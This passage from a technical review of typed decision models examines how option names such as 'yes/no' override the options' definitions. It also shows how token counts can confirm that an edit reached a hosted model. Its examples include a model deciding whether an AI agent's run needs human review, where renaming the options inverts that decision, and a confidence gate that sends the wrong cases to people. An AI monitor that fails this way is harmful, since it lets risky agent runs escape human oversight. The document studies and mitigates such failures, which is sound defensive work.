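One of the tasks is to decide whether a person should look at the log of an AI agent's run. The instruction is "This trace requires human review", and the swap changes the options like this:

| Option name | Original definition | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| no | No human attention is warranted. | A human should inspect this run. |
| yes | A human should inspect this run. | No human attention is warranted. |

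Suppose the agent deleted the wrong files, so someone should inspect the run. The correct answer is "yes" before the swap and "no" after it, because the two names have exchanged definitions. A model that returns "yes" both times requests an inspection before the swap and rules one out after it. Sun and colleagues count a flip when the model picks a different definition, so returning the same name both times counts as a flip in this test.

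The swap changes the definitions of two options, so it isn't strictly a single edit. Each of the other renamings in this section also changes at least two names.

Swapping the definitions also changes their order, which can flip some decisions by itself. The neutral names control for this, since "0" and "1" go through the same swap but have little meaning that could contradict a definition. These are the flip rates, in per cent:

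| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9 | 19.5 | 32.5 |
| false/true | 49.7 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| absent/present | 47.8 | 24.1 | 15.2 |
| negative/positive | 48.3 | 23.4 | 4.2 |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| 0/1 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| A/B | 6.0 | 26.0 | 1.7 |

Laya and Jev answered the same 1,200 questions about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer service. Jev's noise floor, measured on 300 of them, was at most 1.33%. Jev's rate for yes/no is about 24 times that figure, and its rates for 0/1 and A/B are close to the noise floor.

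Random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce" behaved like the neutral names, with average flip rates of 6.9% on Laya and 2.0% on Jev. The problem for these two models is therefore names that already mean something, rather than unfamiliar names.

For Open-Jev, neutral names flipped the fewest decisions only when the results for 0/1 and A/B are averaged, although Sun and colleagues report this pattern for all three models. Swapping the definitions of A and B flipped more of Open-Jev's decisions than swapping those of "yes" and "no", and individual pairs of random strings flipped from 2.0% to 31.6%. Its balanced accuracy before the swap (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was also only 60% to 64%, when guessing gives 50%.

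### What the fall in AUC means

A flip rate doesn't show whether the swap made Laya unsure or made it consistently wrong. To find out, Sun and colleagues used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Pick one run at random that needs an inspection and one that doesn't. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the probabilities that the model gives to "A human should inspect this run" in the two cases, then, leaving ties aside,

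$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)$$

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 100% and a random one has 50%. With yes/no names, the swap lowered Laya's AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%. Laya then ranked the negative example above the positive one in about 77% of pairs.

For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a disastrous run and 0.2 for a harmless one. If it ignores the definitions, it returns the same numbers after they are swapped. But "yes" now means that no attention is needed, so the probability of "A human should inspect this run" is 0.1 for the disastrous run and 0.8 for the harmless one. Moving the decision threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to send the disastrous run to a person also sends the harmless one.

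If Laya had ignored the definitions completely, its AUC would have fallen to 100 − 93.8 = 6.2%. The definitions therefore had some influence, though much less than the names.

With the names "negative" and "positive", the swap flipped 48.3% of Laya's decisions but lowered its AUC only from 82.6% to 75.8%. The ranking stayed mostly intact while the decision boundary moved, so a new threshold could correct many of these errors. By contrast, with yes/no names, Jev's AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1% and its balanced accuracy fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, which is close to guessing.

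### Is a contradictory request a fair test?

If an option is called "no" but defined as "A human should inspect this run", a person might suspect a misprint. The definition is explicit, but it contradicts the name, and a sensible reader might not always follow it. Renaming options without creating a contradiction is a fairer test.

Such renaming made little difference to Jev's accuracy. Before any swap, balanced accuracy averaged 71.1% with yes/no and false/true names, 71.5% with neutral names and 71.5% with random strings. There is no sign that ordinary names make Jev worse at these tasks, though individual decisions may have changed in both directions.

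Sun and colleagues replaced the option names with A, B, C and so on in 683 questions that had three to sixteen options. This changed 52.4% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The original names may have contained information that the definitions lacked. Either way, Laya had been relying on the names, and the letters did not contradict the definitions.

### One expression in the code

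Azizi and colleagues looked for the cause in the rendering of two open models: Laya, which puts each option's name in front of its definition, and Von, which leaves the name out. In a ticket-routing example with the options "hold" and "escalate", the two models receive text like this:

| Laya | Von |
|---|---|
| hold: none of the above applies | none of the above applies |
| escalate: an Enterprise customer wants a refund | an Enterprise customer wants a refund |

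Von's software uses an option's name to look up its definition and to report the answer. It includes the name in the model's input only if the caller supplied no definition. When Azizi and colleagues sent Von the same routing request with five different sets of option names, Von gave the "escalate" definition a probability of 0.914100 every time.

This comparison alone can't show that the rendering is responsible, because Laya and Von also have different weights and training data. Azizi and colleagues therefore changed the one expression that writes an option, removing the name from Laya's input and adding it to Von's. They did not change the weights, the decision head or the calibration.

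They ran both versions on two sets of questions. The first set has 833 ordinary classification questions about the sentiment of film reviews and about whether one sentence follows from another. The second, PolicyBench, consists of synthetic support tickets with two options each, where only the definitions contain the rule for routing the ticket. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Laya version fine-tuned for typed decisions:

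| Model and questions | Matching names | A and B | Contradicting names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, classification | 84.9 | 79.7 | 13.6 |
| Laya without names, classification | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Von, classification | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Von with names, classification | 85.7 | 85.1 | 22.8 |
| Laya, PolicyBench | 74.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| Laya without names, PolicyBench | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Von, PolicyBench | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
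| Von with names, PolicyBench | 87.5 | 90.8 | 83.4 |

Removing the names necessarily made Laya exactly invariant, because requests that differ only in their names then become identical. Von's input usually omits the names, and adding them alone lowered its accuracy with contradicting names from 85.1% to 22.8%.

An option name such as "positive" describes the class well in a sentiment task, so removing the names lowers Laya's accuracy by about four points. But "escalate" doesn't indicate which customers qualify under a routing policy, and removing the names there raises accuracy by about 15 points. When the options had their ordinary names, Laya gave the same answer as it did for an empty ticket on 63.4% of PolicyBench questions. Renaming the options A and B reduced this to 52.4%, so the meaningful names had been making Laya rely less on the ticket.

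Contradicting names also did less harm on PolicyBench than matching ones, which is unexpected. In this set, the contradiction is between an action such as "hold" and a policy, and how strongly the word influences the answer depends on the policy. Another Laya version showed the more expected pattern, falling from 79.1% to 53.0% when the names contradicted the definitions.

In the first version of PolicyBench, Azizi and colleagues defined one option as "none of the above applies." Swapping the letters A and B then changed Laya's accuracy by 6.6 points, which looked like a bias toward one letter. When they rewrote the questions so that both definitions were equally specific, the difference shrank to 0.2 points. Laya had tended to choose the option with the more specific definition, and a tester who uses a catch-all option could easily mistake this for an effect of the option names.

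### The two-call test

A developer can check whether names affect a model without seeing its code. Azizi and colleagues propose a test with two calls:

1. Send a request with its normal option names and save the probabilities.
2. Replace the names, for example with A and B, and send the request again. Keep the state, the instructions, the definitions and their order the same.
3. Match the two sets of probabilities by definition. If "escalate" became "B", compare the first probability for "escalate" with the second for "B".
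4. If the probabilities are identical, the model behaves like Von. If they differ, it behaves like Laya.

The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so developers can run it on their own data. It should compare probabilities as well as decisions, because renaming an option can change its probability without changing the decision. On PolicyBench, renaming the options to A and B changed only 19% of Laya's decisions, so a tester who checked only the decision on a single question would miss the effect about four times out of five.

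On a hosted model, the tester also has to send each version several times, since a small difference may be noise. Renaming can also change the order of the options, because some software sorts their names alphabetically. A request that lists "hold" before "escalate" would then reach the model in the opposite order, while one that lists A before B would keep its order. The probabilities could differ because the definitions changed order, even if the model never received the names. The tester can avoid this by choosing new names that sort in the same order as the old ones.

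An identical result is expected if the name never enters the input, but it doesn't prove that the name is left out. Jev's rounded probabilities could hide a small change, or the name might enter the input and have no effect on that question. Both explanations become less likely if the results stay identical for several meaningful names on questions with close probabilities.

A model that can't do the task may also pass this test if its answers don't depend on the input. Azizi and colleagues scored the answer options with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. With contradicting names, it returned the same decision on every PolicyBench question, whatever the ticket contained. To rule this out, the tester can send an empty state and check that the answers change.

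A model can pass the test and still mishandle the rest of the request. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, Von returned nearly the same probabilities as before, though the correct answers had reversed. Its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%.

Reading the code settles whether the name enters the input for every request, not just the ones someone tested. If Von's software builds the same text for "escalate" and "B", the model's output can't depend on which one the caller chose. The developer has to read the version that is running, and can easily confirm that the text is the same by printing the final token sequence for both requests. For a model like Laya, the code shows that the name reaches the input, but the developer still has to measure how much it affects the output.

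### What the mitigations are worth

Azizi and colleagues measured four ways of reducing the effect of names. These are the results for Laya on PolicyBench, where its accuracy with ordinary names was 74.2%:

| Mitigation | Accuracy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Name the options A and B | 89.3% | none |
| Correct for the answer to an empty state | 78.1% | one call per question, reusable |
| Tell the model to ignore the names | 75.6% | one sentence |
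| Flag decisions that change when the names do | 89.2% on the 81% not flagged | one call per decision, plus review |

Neutral names worked best on PolicyBench, but only because its definitions were sufficient on their own. Laya did 5.2 points worse with neutral names on the classification questions, and its accuracy halved on Sun and colleagues' questions with three or more options. A developer should therefore test neutral names on labelled examples before adopting them. They can't be used for Score questions, where a level's name and its definition are the same string.

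The second method estimates how much the model favours each option before it has any evidence. The developer sends the question with an empty state ($\varnothing$), then divides each later probability by the one from that call:

$$\tilde p(o\mid s)\propto\frac{p(o\mid s)}{p(o\mid\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model gives "escalate" 0.75 and "hold" 0.25 for an empty ticket, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real one. Dividing each real-ticket probability by its empty-ticket probability gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 0.33 and 0.67. The corrected decision is "hold" because the real ticket made "escalate" less likely than the empty ticket did.

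Azizi and colleagues recommend the correction for models that use names, but their results are mixed. Although names affect both the fine-tuned Laya and the standard English Laya, the correction raised the accuracy of the first by 3.9 points and lowered the accuracy of the second by 7.5 points. It reduced Von's accuracy to 50%, the level expected from guessing. An empty request to Von still contains the definitions, so the correction removed the information Von needed to answer.

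Telling Laya that the names were arbitrary and that the definitions determined the answer gained only 1.4 points.

The fourth method runs each decision twice, once with ordinary names and once with neutral ones, and sends the decision to a person if the two answers differ. It flagged 19% of the decisions, and about 90% of those were errors, but it missed a third of Laya's errors. Using only neutral names gave about the same accuracy without human review, so running each decision twice makes sense mainly when the names have to keep their meaning.

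A confidence gate is a poor substitute for any of these. With matching names on the classification questions, Laya's confidence predicted well whether its answer was right (AUC 81.2%). With contradicting names, the AUC fell to 24.3%. Its wrong answers then usually had higher confidence than its right ones, so a gate would tend to execute the wrong decisions and send the right ones to a person.

### Rendering, training and the decision head

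Azizi and colleagues write that earlier work blamed the constrained decision head, the part of a typed decision model that produces one score per declared option. They are referring to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, which they cite under an earlier title containing the phrase "a constrained decision head follows the option name". Their reading is understandable, because that title presents the head as the part that goes wrong, but the title does not identify the head as the cause. The current title refers to typed decision models in general.

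In the current text, Sun and colleagues suggest more narrowly that the head is "one possible reason" why yes/no names affect Open-Jev less than Laya, and they acknowledge that Open-Jev's low accuracy may also explain the difference. Laya computes each score at a single marker token placed in front of the option, while Open-Jev averages over all the tokens in the option's name and definition, so a one-word name makes up only a small part of the average.

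The patches show that a decision head alone can't produce the effect. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input but kept its decision head, the effect disappeared. Ordinary language models without a decision head also showed the effect. When these models scored the options directly, replacing meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy on PolicyBench by 12.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.3 points for Mistral-7B. But these experiments don't test the suggestion about averaging, because they didn't include Open-Jev.

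Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, traced the effect of an option's name through Laya's network. On 951 synthetic questions, they paired each option's name with another option's definition. The released Laya picked the option with the correct name 52.7% of the time and the one with the correct definition 29.8% of the time. This independently confirms the basic effect.

According to *Maya a1* (2026), a study of option order, 93.7% of Laya's parameters are in its encoder, the network that processes the text, and about 6% are in the decision head on top of it. In an encoder, each token takes in information from other tokens through attention. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each option's marker to its name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. In a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned, this cut the share of decisions that followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with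 the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the marker to the definition instead made the model follow names more often.

Copying the marker's internal state from a run with the original names into a run with misplaced ones fully restored the correct option's lead by layer 24. Repairing the name itself at that layer had no effect, because the misplaced name had already caused the error inside the encoder, before the head computed a score.

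The evidence for which exact layers matter is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the model would read names in the first third of the network, and 9 of the 12 predictions they could score were wrong. They chose the layers after seeing the results for two kinds of question, but blocking the same layers worked about as well on two other kinds, where name-following fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. They tested only synthetic texts and one architecture, Laya.

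A training experiment by Khan and colleagues complicates the claim that the rendering is the cause. They fine-tuned another copy of Laya on the same data plus extra examples in which the names were neutral strings or belonged to other options' definitions. This copy still received each option's name next to its definition, yet it followed misplaced names only 10.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Adding only the examples with neutral strings lowered the rate just to 51.6%, while adding only those with misplaced names lowered it to 6.8%. Apparently, the training data has to include examples in which the name is wrong.

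The training worked less well on kinds of question it had not included. In a pair of models trained without two of the four kinds, it reduced name-following on those two from 68.2% to 27.3%. The training also did not stop the models from reading the names. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the definitions in models trained this way, name-following returned to 56% to 58%.

Writing the name into the input therefore makes the failure possible, and training strongly affects how often it happens. Removing the name is the more reliable fix if the definitions are complete. Training with misplaced names works better for a service whose callers sometimes write short definitions or none, because the model can still use the names.

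Nobody outside TypeSafe can check which of these accounts applies to Jev. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of Jev and Laya, notes that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, size or training data, and Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev. But Sun and colleagues' control shows that Jev's renderer does not always omit the name, as Von's does when there is a definition. The order of the definitions changed in the same way under both sets of names, but the swap flipped 32.5% of decisions with yes/no and 2.1% with 0/1. The names must have reached Jev, though they could have appeared next to the definitions, in a separate list or in some other encoding.

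## Checking by token counts that an edit was processed

Sun and colleagues could tell that option names reach Jev because its decisions depended on them. An edit that doesn't change the model's decision gives no such evidence, and if the model is a hosted service, the tester can't read its code to see what happened to the edit. But the service usually reports the number of input tokens with each reply, and an edit that lengthens the text should raise that number.

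Token accounting means predicting how many tokens an edit should add and comparing that prediction with the change in the reported count. No published study seems to have tested how well this works for confirming edits. The method is based on services' documentation of their token counts and on audits that compare token counts for other reasons, mainly to find hidden prompts and overcharging.

### A worked example with filler

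Let $c(x)$ be the count that the service reports for request $x$, and $t(x)$ the tester's own count of the text. For an original $x$ and an edited version $x'$, the tester checks whether

$$c(x')-c(x)=t(x')-t(x)$$

Subtracting removes the tokens of any fixed text that the service adds to every request, such as its own instructions. The tester can compute $t$ with a local tokeniser if the service uses a public one. Some services also have an endpoint that returns the token count for a request, and OpenAI's *Input Tokens* documents one. Either way, the tester should count the whole text before and after the edit, since an insertion can change how the neighbouring letters split into tokens.

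Many single edits add only one or two tokens, so it makes sense to test the field with filler first. In this invented example, a support ticket has a subject, a message body and a log from the customer's app. The tester adds filler to the end of one field at a time, and the service reports these input counts:

| Filler tokens | Added to body | Added to subject | Added to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
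| 10 | 322 | 312 | 322 |
| 20 | 332 | 312 | 330 |
| 40 | 352 | 312 | 330 |

The body has a slope of one: each token of filler adds one token to the count, so the service counts text in that field. The subject has a slope of zero, so either some stage dropped it or the service doesn't count it. For the log, the count rises by 10, then by 8, then stops rising, which suggests that software truncates the log. A straight line fitted to the log's four counts would have a slope of 0.43, which could be mistaken for partial counting, so the tester should look at the change at each step.

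A plateau shows that some text was lost but not which text. In this example, if software trims the log from the end, it cuts off the filler. If the tester had put the filler at the start, the counts would be the same, but the software would have cut the last lines of the log instead. If all the fields stop rising at the same total, the limit probably applies to the whole request.

The slope can also exceed one. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* points out that most open typed decision models build a separate prompt for each question, so they process the state once per question. If a service counts all of that text, edits to the state will have a slope of three in a request with three questions. Repeating the test with a single question should bring the slope down to one. If it doesn't, the tester may have the wrong tokeniser.

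Common short words separated by single spaces make good filler, because most tokenisers turn each one into a single token. Runs of spaces or full stops are a poor choice, because normalisers delete them and tokenisers merge them. *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* (2026) also padded requests with irrelevant context, up to 16,384 tokens, but to measure speed and accuracy.

Once the field passes, the tester removes the filler and applies the real edit. For example, an edit might double the space in two places, which adds two tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser. If a service with a similar tokeniser reports the same count as for the unedited text, its software has probably collapsed the spaces, and an unchanged decision is not evidence of robustness.

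The result can greatly change the tester's conclusion. In an earlier invented case, a tester who saw no flip was left with a 12% chance that some stage had lost the edit. Suppose the token count changes as predicted for 99% of edits that arrive and for 5% of edits that are lost, because some services count text before dropping it. If the count changes as predicted, the chance that the edit was lost falls from 12% to 0.7%; otherwise it rises to 93%.

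### What "input tokens" includes

Services differ in what they count as input tokens. AWS's *TokenUsage*, part of the Amazon Bedrock documentation, defines the input count as the number of tokens "sent in the request to the model". This definition doesn't specify whether the service counts tokens before or after any trimming.

The most common source of confusion is prompt caching. Many services store the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. This kind of cache can't hide an edit, because the reuse has to stop at the first token that differs. But it moves tokens between the reported fields. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when AI agents should consult a stronger model, counts cached tokens as part of the prompt and calculates the fresh input as

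$$f=n_{\text{prompt}}-n_{\text{cached}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request has 1,500 tokens and the first 1,200 are cached, so the fresh input is 300. An edit at the start adds five tokens. The total rises to 1,505, as predicted, but nothing after the edit can come from the cache, so the fresh input also rises to 1,505. A tester who looked only at the fresh input would see a rise of 1,205 tokens for a five-token edit.

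The tester therefore needs the total input count. Some services report it directly, while others require the user to add it up. OpenRouter's *OpenResponsesUsage* lists cached tokens as a detail under the input count. Anthropic's API has reported cache reads and writes in fields separate from its main input count. Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, a draft format for software that sits between programs and model providers, converts these different counts into a single input count that includes cache reads and writes.

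For Jev, the input count is more useful than the output count. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) lists a price for Jev's input, a price of zero for its output and no separate price for cached input, though the missing price doesn't show whether TypeSafe caches anything. The output count is harder to interpret because Jev generates no text, yet *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* lists 181 output tokens for it. Compatible servers may also count differently. *ThinkJev* notes that its output count, unlike Jev's, includes the tokens generated during reasoning.

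A service might also count tokens in the raw request instead of in the text it renders for the model. Adding forty spaces between two fields of the JSON, outside any quotation marks, can test this. A JSON parser discards those spaces, so the model can't receive them. If the count still rises, the service is counting the raw request, and a slope of one shows only that the text reached the service.

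### Jev's reported counts

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Readouts for Text-Mediated Video Anomaly Detection*, published figures that resemble an unplanned filler test of Jev. They gave text descriptions of 40 videos to Jev and to Qwen3-4B, an open model with a public tokeniser, and asked whether anything violent or dangerous was happening at a certain frame. Some requests contained a summary of the scene and others contained a list of captions, and their lengths varied. These are the input counts for 200 requests of each kind from one of the two datasets, UCF-Crime, using a Noul question on Jev:

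| Input | Shortest | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Jev | 371 | 394 | 424 | 436 |
| Summary, Qwen | 139 | 162 | 192 | 204 |
| Captions, Jev | 601 | 649.5 | 682.05 | 692 |
| Captions, Qwen | 291 | 339 | 371.05 | 382 |

For summaries, Jev's count is 232 tokens above Qwen's at all four points, and both counts rise by 65 tokens from the shortest request to the longest. The gap is also 232 at all four points in the other dataset, XD-Violence. This is strong evidence that TypeSafe's count includes the full text of the state and rises one for one with Qwen's, and that Qwen's tokeniser predicts it very well for English prose. The four points come from two separately sorted lists, not from matched requests, but the gap would be very unlikely to stay the same if the two tokenisers split the text differently.

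Qin and colleagues warn against treating the two counts as interchangeable. The gap between them varies, and for captions it is 310 to 311 tokens, which is 78 or 79 more than for summaries. Captions come as a list of about ten entries, so the difference may arise because Jev's software adds about eight tokens of punctuation or labels to each. Whatever the cause, anyone adding an entry to a list should calibrate with list entries, because filler in a paragraph may give a different slope.

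The token count also seems to include the options. Asking for a rating with an eleven-option Choice, instead of a yes-or-no probability with a Noul, added exactly 338 tokens at every point, in both datasets and for both kinds of text. The number of tokens for the question and its options didn't depend on the length of the state.

A tester could use token counts to investigate further how Jev handles option names. If lengthening a name by ten tokens raises the count by ten, the service counts the name once. If the count rises by twenty, the name may appear in two places. Von leaves out the names of options that have definitions, so lengthening one of those names wouldn't change a count of the rendered text.

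None of these figures show that the model processed everything the service counted. Qin and colleagues say they don't know whether TypeSafe's server truncates text, so they couldn't verify that it kept the part of the request naming the target frame.

### Hidden prompts

Auditors already compare token counts to detect text that a provider adds without telling the customer. *AgentProv* (2026) counted the tokens in its own messages using each model's official chat template, the standard layout for its prompts. It then compared these counts with the counts from 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The two counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, and some of those endpoints were adding a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text).

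In a controlled test, *AgentProv* gave five open models a hidden prompt, a system message containing only a space. The outputs of three models changed so much that an existing statistical test of model identity wrongly classified them as different models.

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found much larger additions. When asked for today's date through OpenRouter, GPT-4o used 12 input tokens and Grok 4.7 used 1,247. The difference of 1,235 tokens was the same for every message. From the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's input tokens came from the cache, so that part of the hidden text must be identical each time.

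A fixed prefix like this doesn't affect the difference between two token counts, because it adds the same number to both. Hidden text that depends on the request is a bigger problem. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 reported 19 more tokens than other providers of the same model, but only 1 more when Parikh sent his own system prompt, probably because it replaced a default one. The change in token count there would therefore have been misleading for an edit that added a system prompt. If the new prompt added ten tokens at other providers, it would have lowered the count at this endpoint by eight.

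Some text may also reach a model without appearing in the count. Five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the correct date although the count was only 11 or 12 tokens, about the length of the question. The date may have come from uncounted prompt text. Parikh concludes that reported tokens are a lower bound on added context. For the same reason, a slope of zero doesn't prove that a field was dropped.

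### Other ways a count can mislead

Token counts can't reveal an edit that replaces text with other text of the same token length, such as Tran's "off" for "of". The tester can temporarily put a word with more tokens in the same place and check that the count rises. A rise shows that the service counts text at that position, but a spell-checker might still change "off" back to "of" and leave the longer word alone.

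Predicted token counts can be badly wrong if the tokeniser is unknown. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of choosing between models, the input token counts for Qwen-3.5-9B were 2.0 times those for the GPT models on the same queries, while those for Kimi-K2.5 were 0.99 times as high. A single matching count doesn't identify the tokeniser either. Parikh found an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that served Gemma 4, a model from another company, and its counts were only three or four tokens above those of real Maverick endpoints. Filler tests with several kinds of text are a better guide than a single total.

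Truncation is the most serious problem, because a service can count the full request and then trim it before it reaches the model. The count would still rise by one for each added token, even though the model received none of the added text. This is most likely with long inputs. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) gives the limit for Jev 1.13.0 as 32,000 tokens, half the figure that Tom's Hardware reported at launch, so a tester should check which limit applies to their requests. That study recorded over-long inputs as unsupported instead of shortening them, which makes the loss visible.

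Text can also be missing before anyone sends a request. In 17 of the 240 records in the data for *JevBreak*, the dataset's field limits had truncated evidence. The token count would still match in these cases, because the missing text was never in the request.

A cache that stores whole answers is more dangerous than prompt caching because it can return an old reply to an edited request. If it also returns the old token count, the missing increase reveals the problem. But if the service counts tokens separately for each request, the count rises as predicted even though the model never ran on the edited text.

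Finally, a provider may misreport its counts. Most research on this concerns output tokens, because providers charge for reasoning that customers often can't see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate how many tokens the reasoning should have taken, given the problem and the solution. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a trusted auditor can reliably catch misreporting after about 70 queries, but the auditor needs access to the provider's model, which ordinary customers of a closed service don't have.

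Audits that rely on weaker evidence can fail. *Token Inflation* (2026) attacked three recent auditing methods and, under one of them, inflated the reported counts by up to 1,469% on average without being caught. Inflation of 50.85% was possible even when the user could see all the reasoning. Input counts are easier to check because the tester wrote the text. If a provider added 20% to every count, the filler test would have a slope of 1.2. But no filler test would detect a provider that counted the text correctly and never gave it to the model.

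*Token Inflation* concludes that customers can verify token counts independently of the provider only if the counts are tied to trusted execution, meaning hardware that can prove which computation it ran. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a prototype that issues signed receipts for token use, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A signature makes a count hard to alter later but doesn't by itself prove that the model used the tokens. For someone testing robustness, a careless count or a forgotten length limit is probably a bigger risk than deliberate fraud.

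Even an accurate token count can't show whether a model's answer depends on the tokens it processed. Azizi and colleagues found that Von could process the negation in a question without its answer depending on it, and an accurate count would still have risen by the length of the negation.

### Other evidence that an edit arrived

Several other checks cover what token counts miss. The weakest are the easiest to do, and a careful tester would do all of them.

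Logging the request body shows what left the tester's computer, but not what the service did with it. The log should contain the exact bytes sent, because a log made before the program converts its data to JSON would miss a dropped field or a changed key order. Liu needed such a log to trace the disappearance of the colon effect to the order of the JSON keys.

Pinning the model version guards against a switch partway through the test, though Liu notes that a version name doesn't guarantee fixed weights. Alternating the original and edited requests protects against changes made under the same name.

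An uncached call shows that the model ran on the edited request, so a null result requires one as much as a success in *JevBreak* did. If the tester can't turn off the service's cache, they can add a new random code to an unrelated field for each pair of requests. The original and edited requests should share the code, so that the edit is still the only difference between them.

Replacing the state with an empty one tests whether the answer depends on the state at all. As a second control, Azizi and colleagues gave the model the state from a different item. This is the better test because a model may treat an empty input as a special case. If the answers are as accurate with the wrong ticket as with the right one, the model isn't using the ticket. Neither control shows whether a particular field reached the model.

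To check a single field, the tester can ask the model a question whose answer appears only in that field. For example, they can add "The reference colour is teal" to the end of the message body and ask for the reference colour, with four colours as options. A model that never received the sentence would guess right a quarter of the time, so its chance of answering correctly in all of five trials with randomly chosen colours is 1 in 1,024. Placing the sentence at the end of a long field also tests for truncation, including truncation after the service has counted the tokens.

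This question should go in a separate request. In Laya, questions sent together can't influence each other, because the software builds a separate input for each. But *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* also describes a design that puts all the questions into one prompt, and nobody outside TypeSafe knows which design Jev uses. The check could also pass when an edit was lost, because a service could deliver the sentence about the colour but strip out a doubled space.

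The strongest evidence that the model processed an edit is a repeatable shift in the probabilities that exceeds the noise floor, because the edit itself causes the shift. The shift can occur without a flip, as it did with Liu's colon edit in the key order that produced no flips.

Questions with probabilities near one half are the best place to look for a shift. For a two-class model with a logistic output, a small change $\Delta z$ in the score changes the probability by about

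$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

At a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.04 in the score moves the probability by 0.01, the smallest step that Jev reports. At 0.98, the same step requires a change of about 0.5. A single step of 0.01 may still be a rounding effect. Qin and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities added up to 0.99 instead of 1.00 in 20 of 800 replies. Averaging over many questions and repeated calls is more reliable.

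### A protocol for reporting a null result

If an edit changes no decisions, these steps separate a robust model from a failed delivery:

1. Before the test, write down the edit, the inputs, the outcome to be measured and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Save the exact body of every request. Check that each pair differs only in the edit, and report the order of the fields and options.
3. Request a fixed model version and record the version in each reply. Alternate original and edited requests, bypass any cache of answers, and send some identical requests again to measure the noise floor.
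4. Add 0, 10, 20 and 40 tokens of filler to the field at the place where the edit will go. Report all four counts, including any cached tokens, and not only the slope.
5. Report the predicted and the observed change in tokens for the edit itself. If the prediction is zero, state that the count can't confirm the edit. If a reply has no usage field, record the count as missing.
6. Ask a question that only the edited field can answer. Then make a drastic edit in the same place, one that ought to change the decision, and report whether it did.
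7. Report the number of flips with an upper limit, along with the average change in probability. After no flips in $n$ independent pairs, the upper 95% limit on the flip rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Give the result with any missing replies counted first as flips and then as non-flips.
8. Limit the conclusion to the model version, the kind of input and the edit that the test covered.

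With invented numbers, a report might read: "Doubling one space in the message body changed none of 200 decisions by version 1.13.0 (upper 95% limit 1.5%). The input token count rose by one in every pair, as predicted. The model answered all five questions about the body correctly, and the drastic edit changed 188 of the 200 decisions. No decision changed when we repeated identical requests." This supports the claim that doubled spaces rarely change the model's decisions on such tickets. If the count had stayed the same in every pair, the report should conclude that the service probably removed the extra space and that the test didn't measure the model's robustness.
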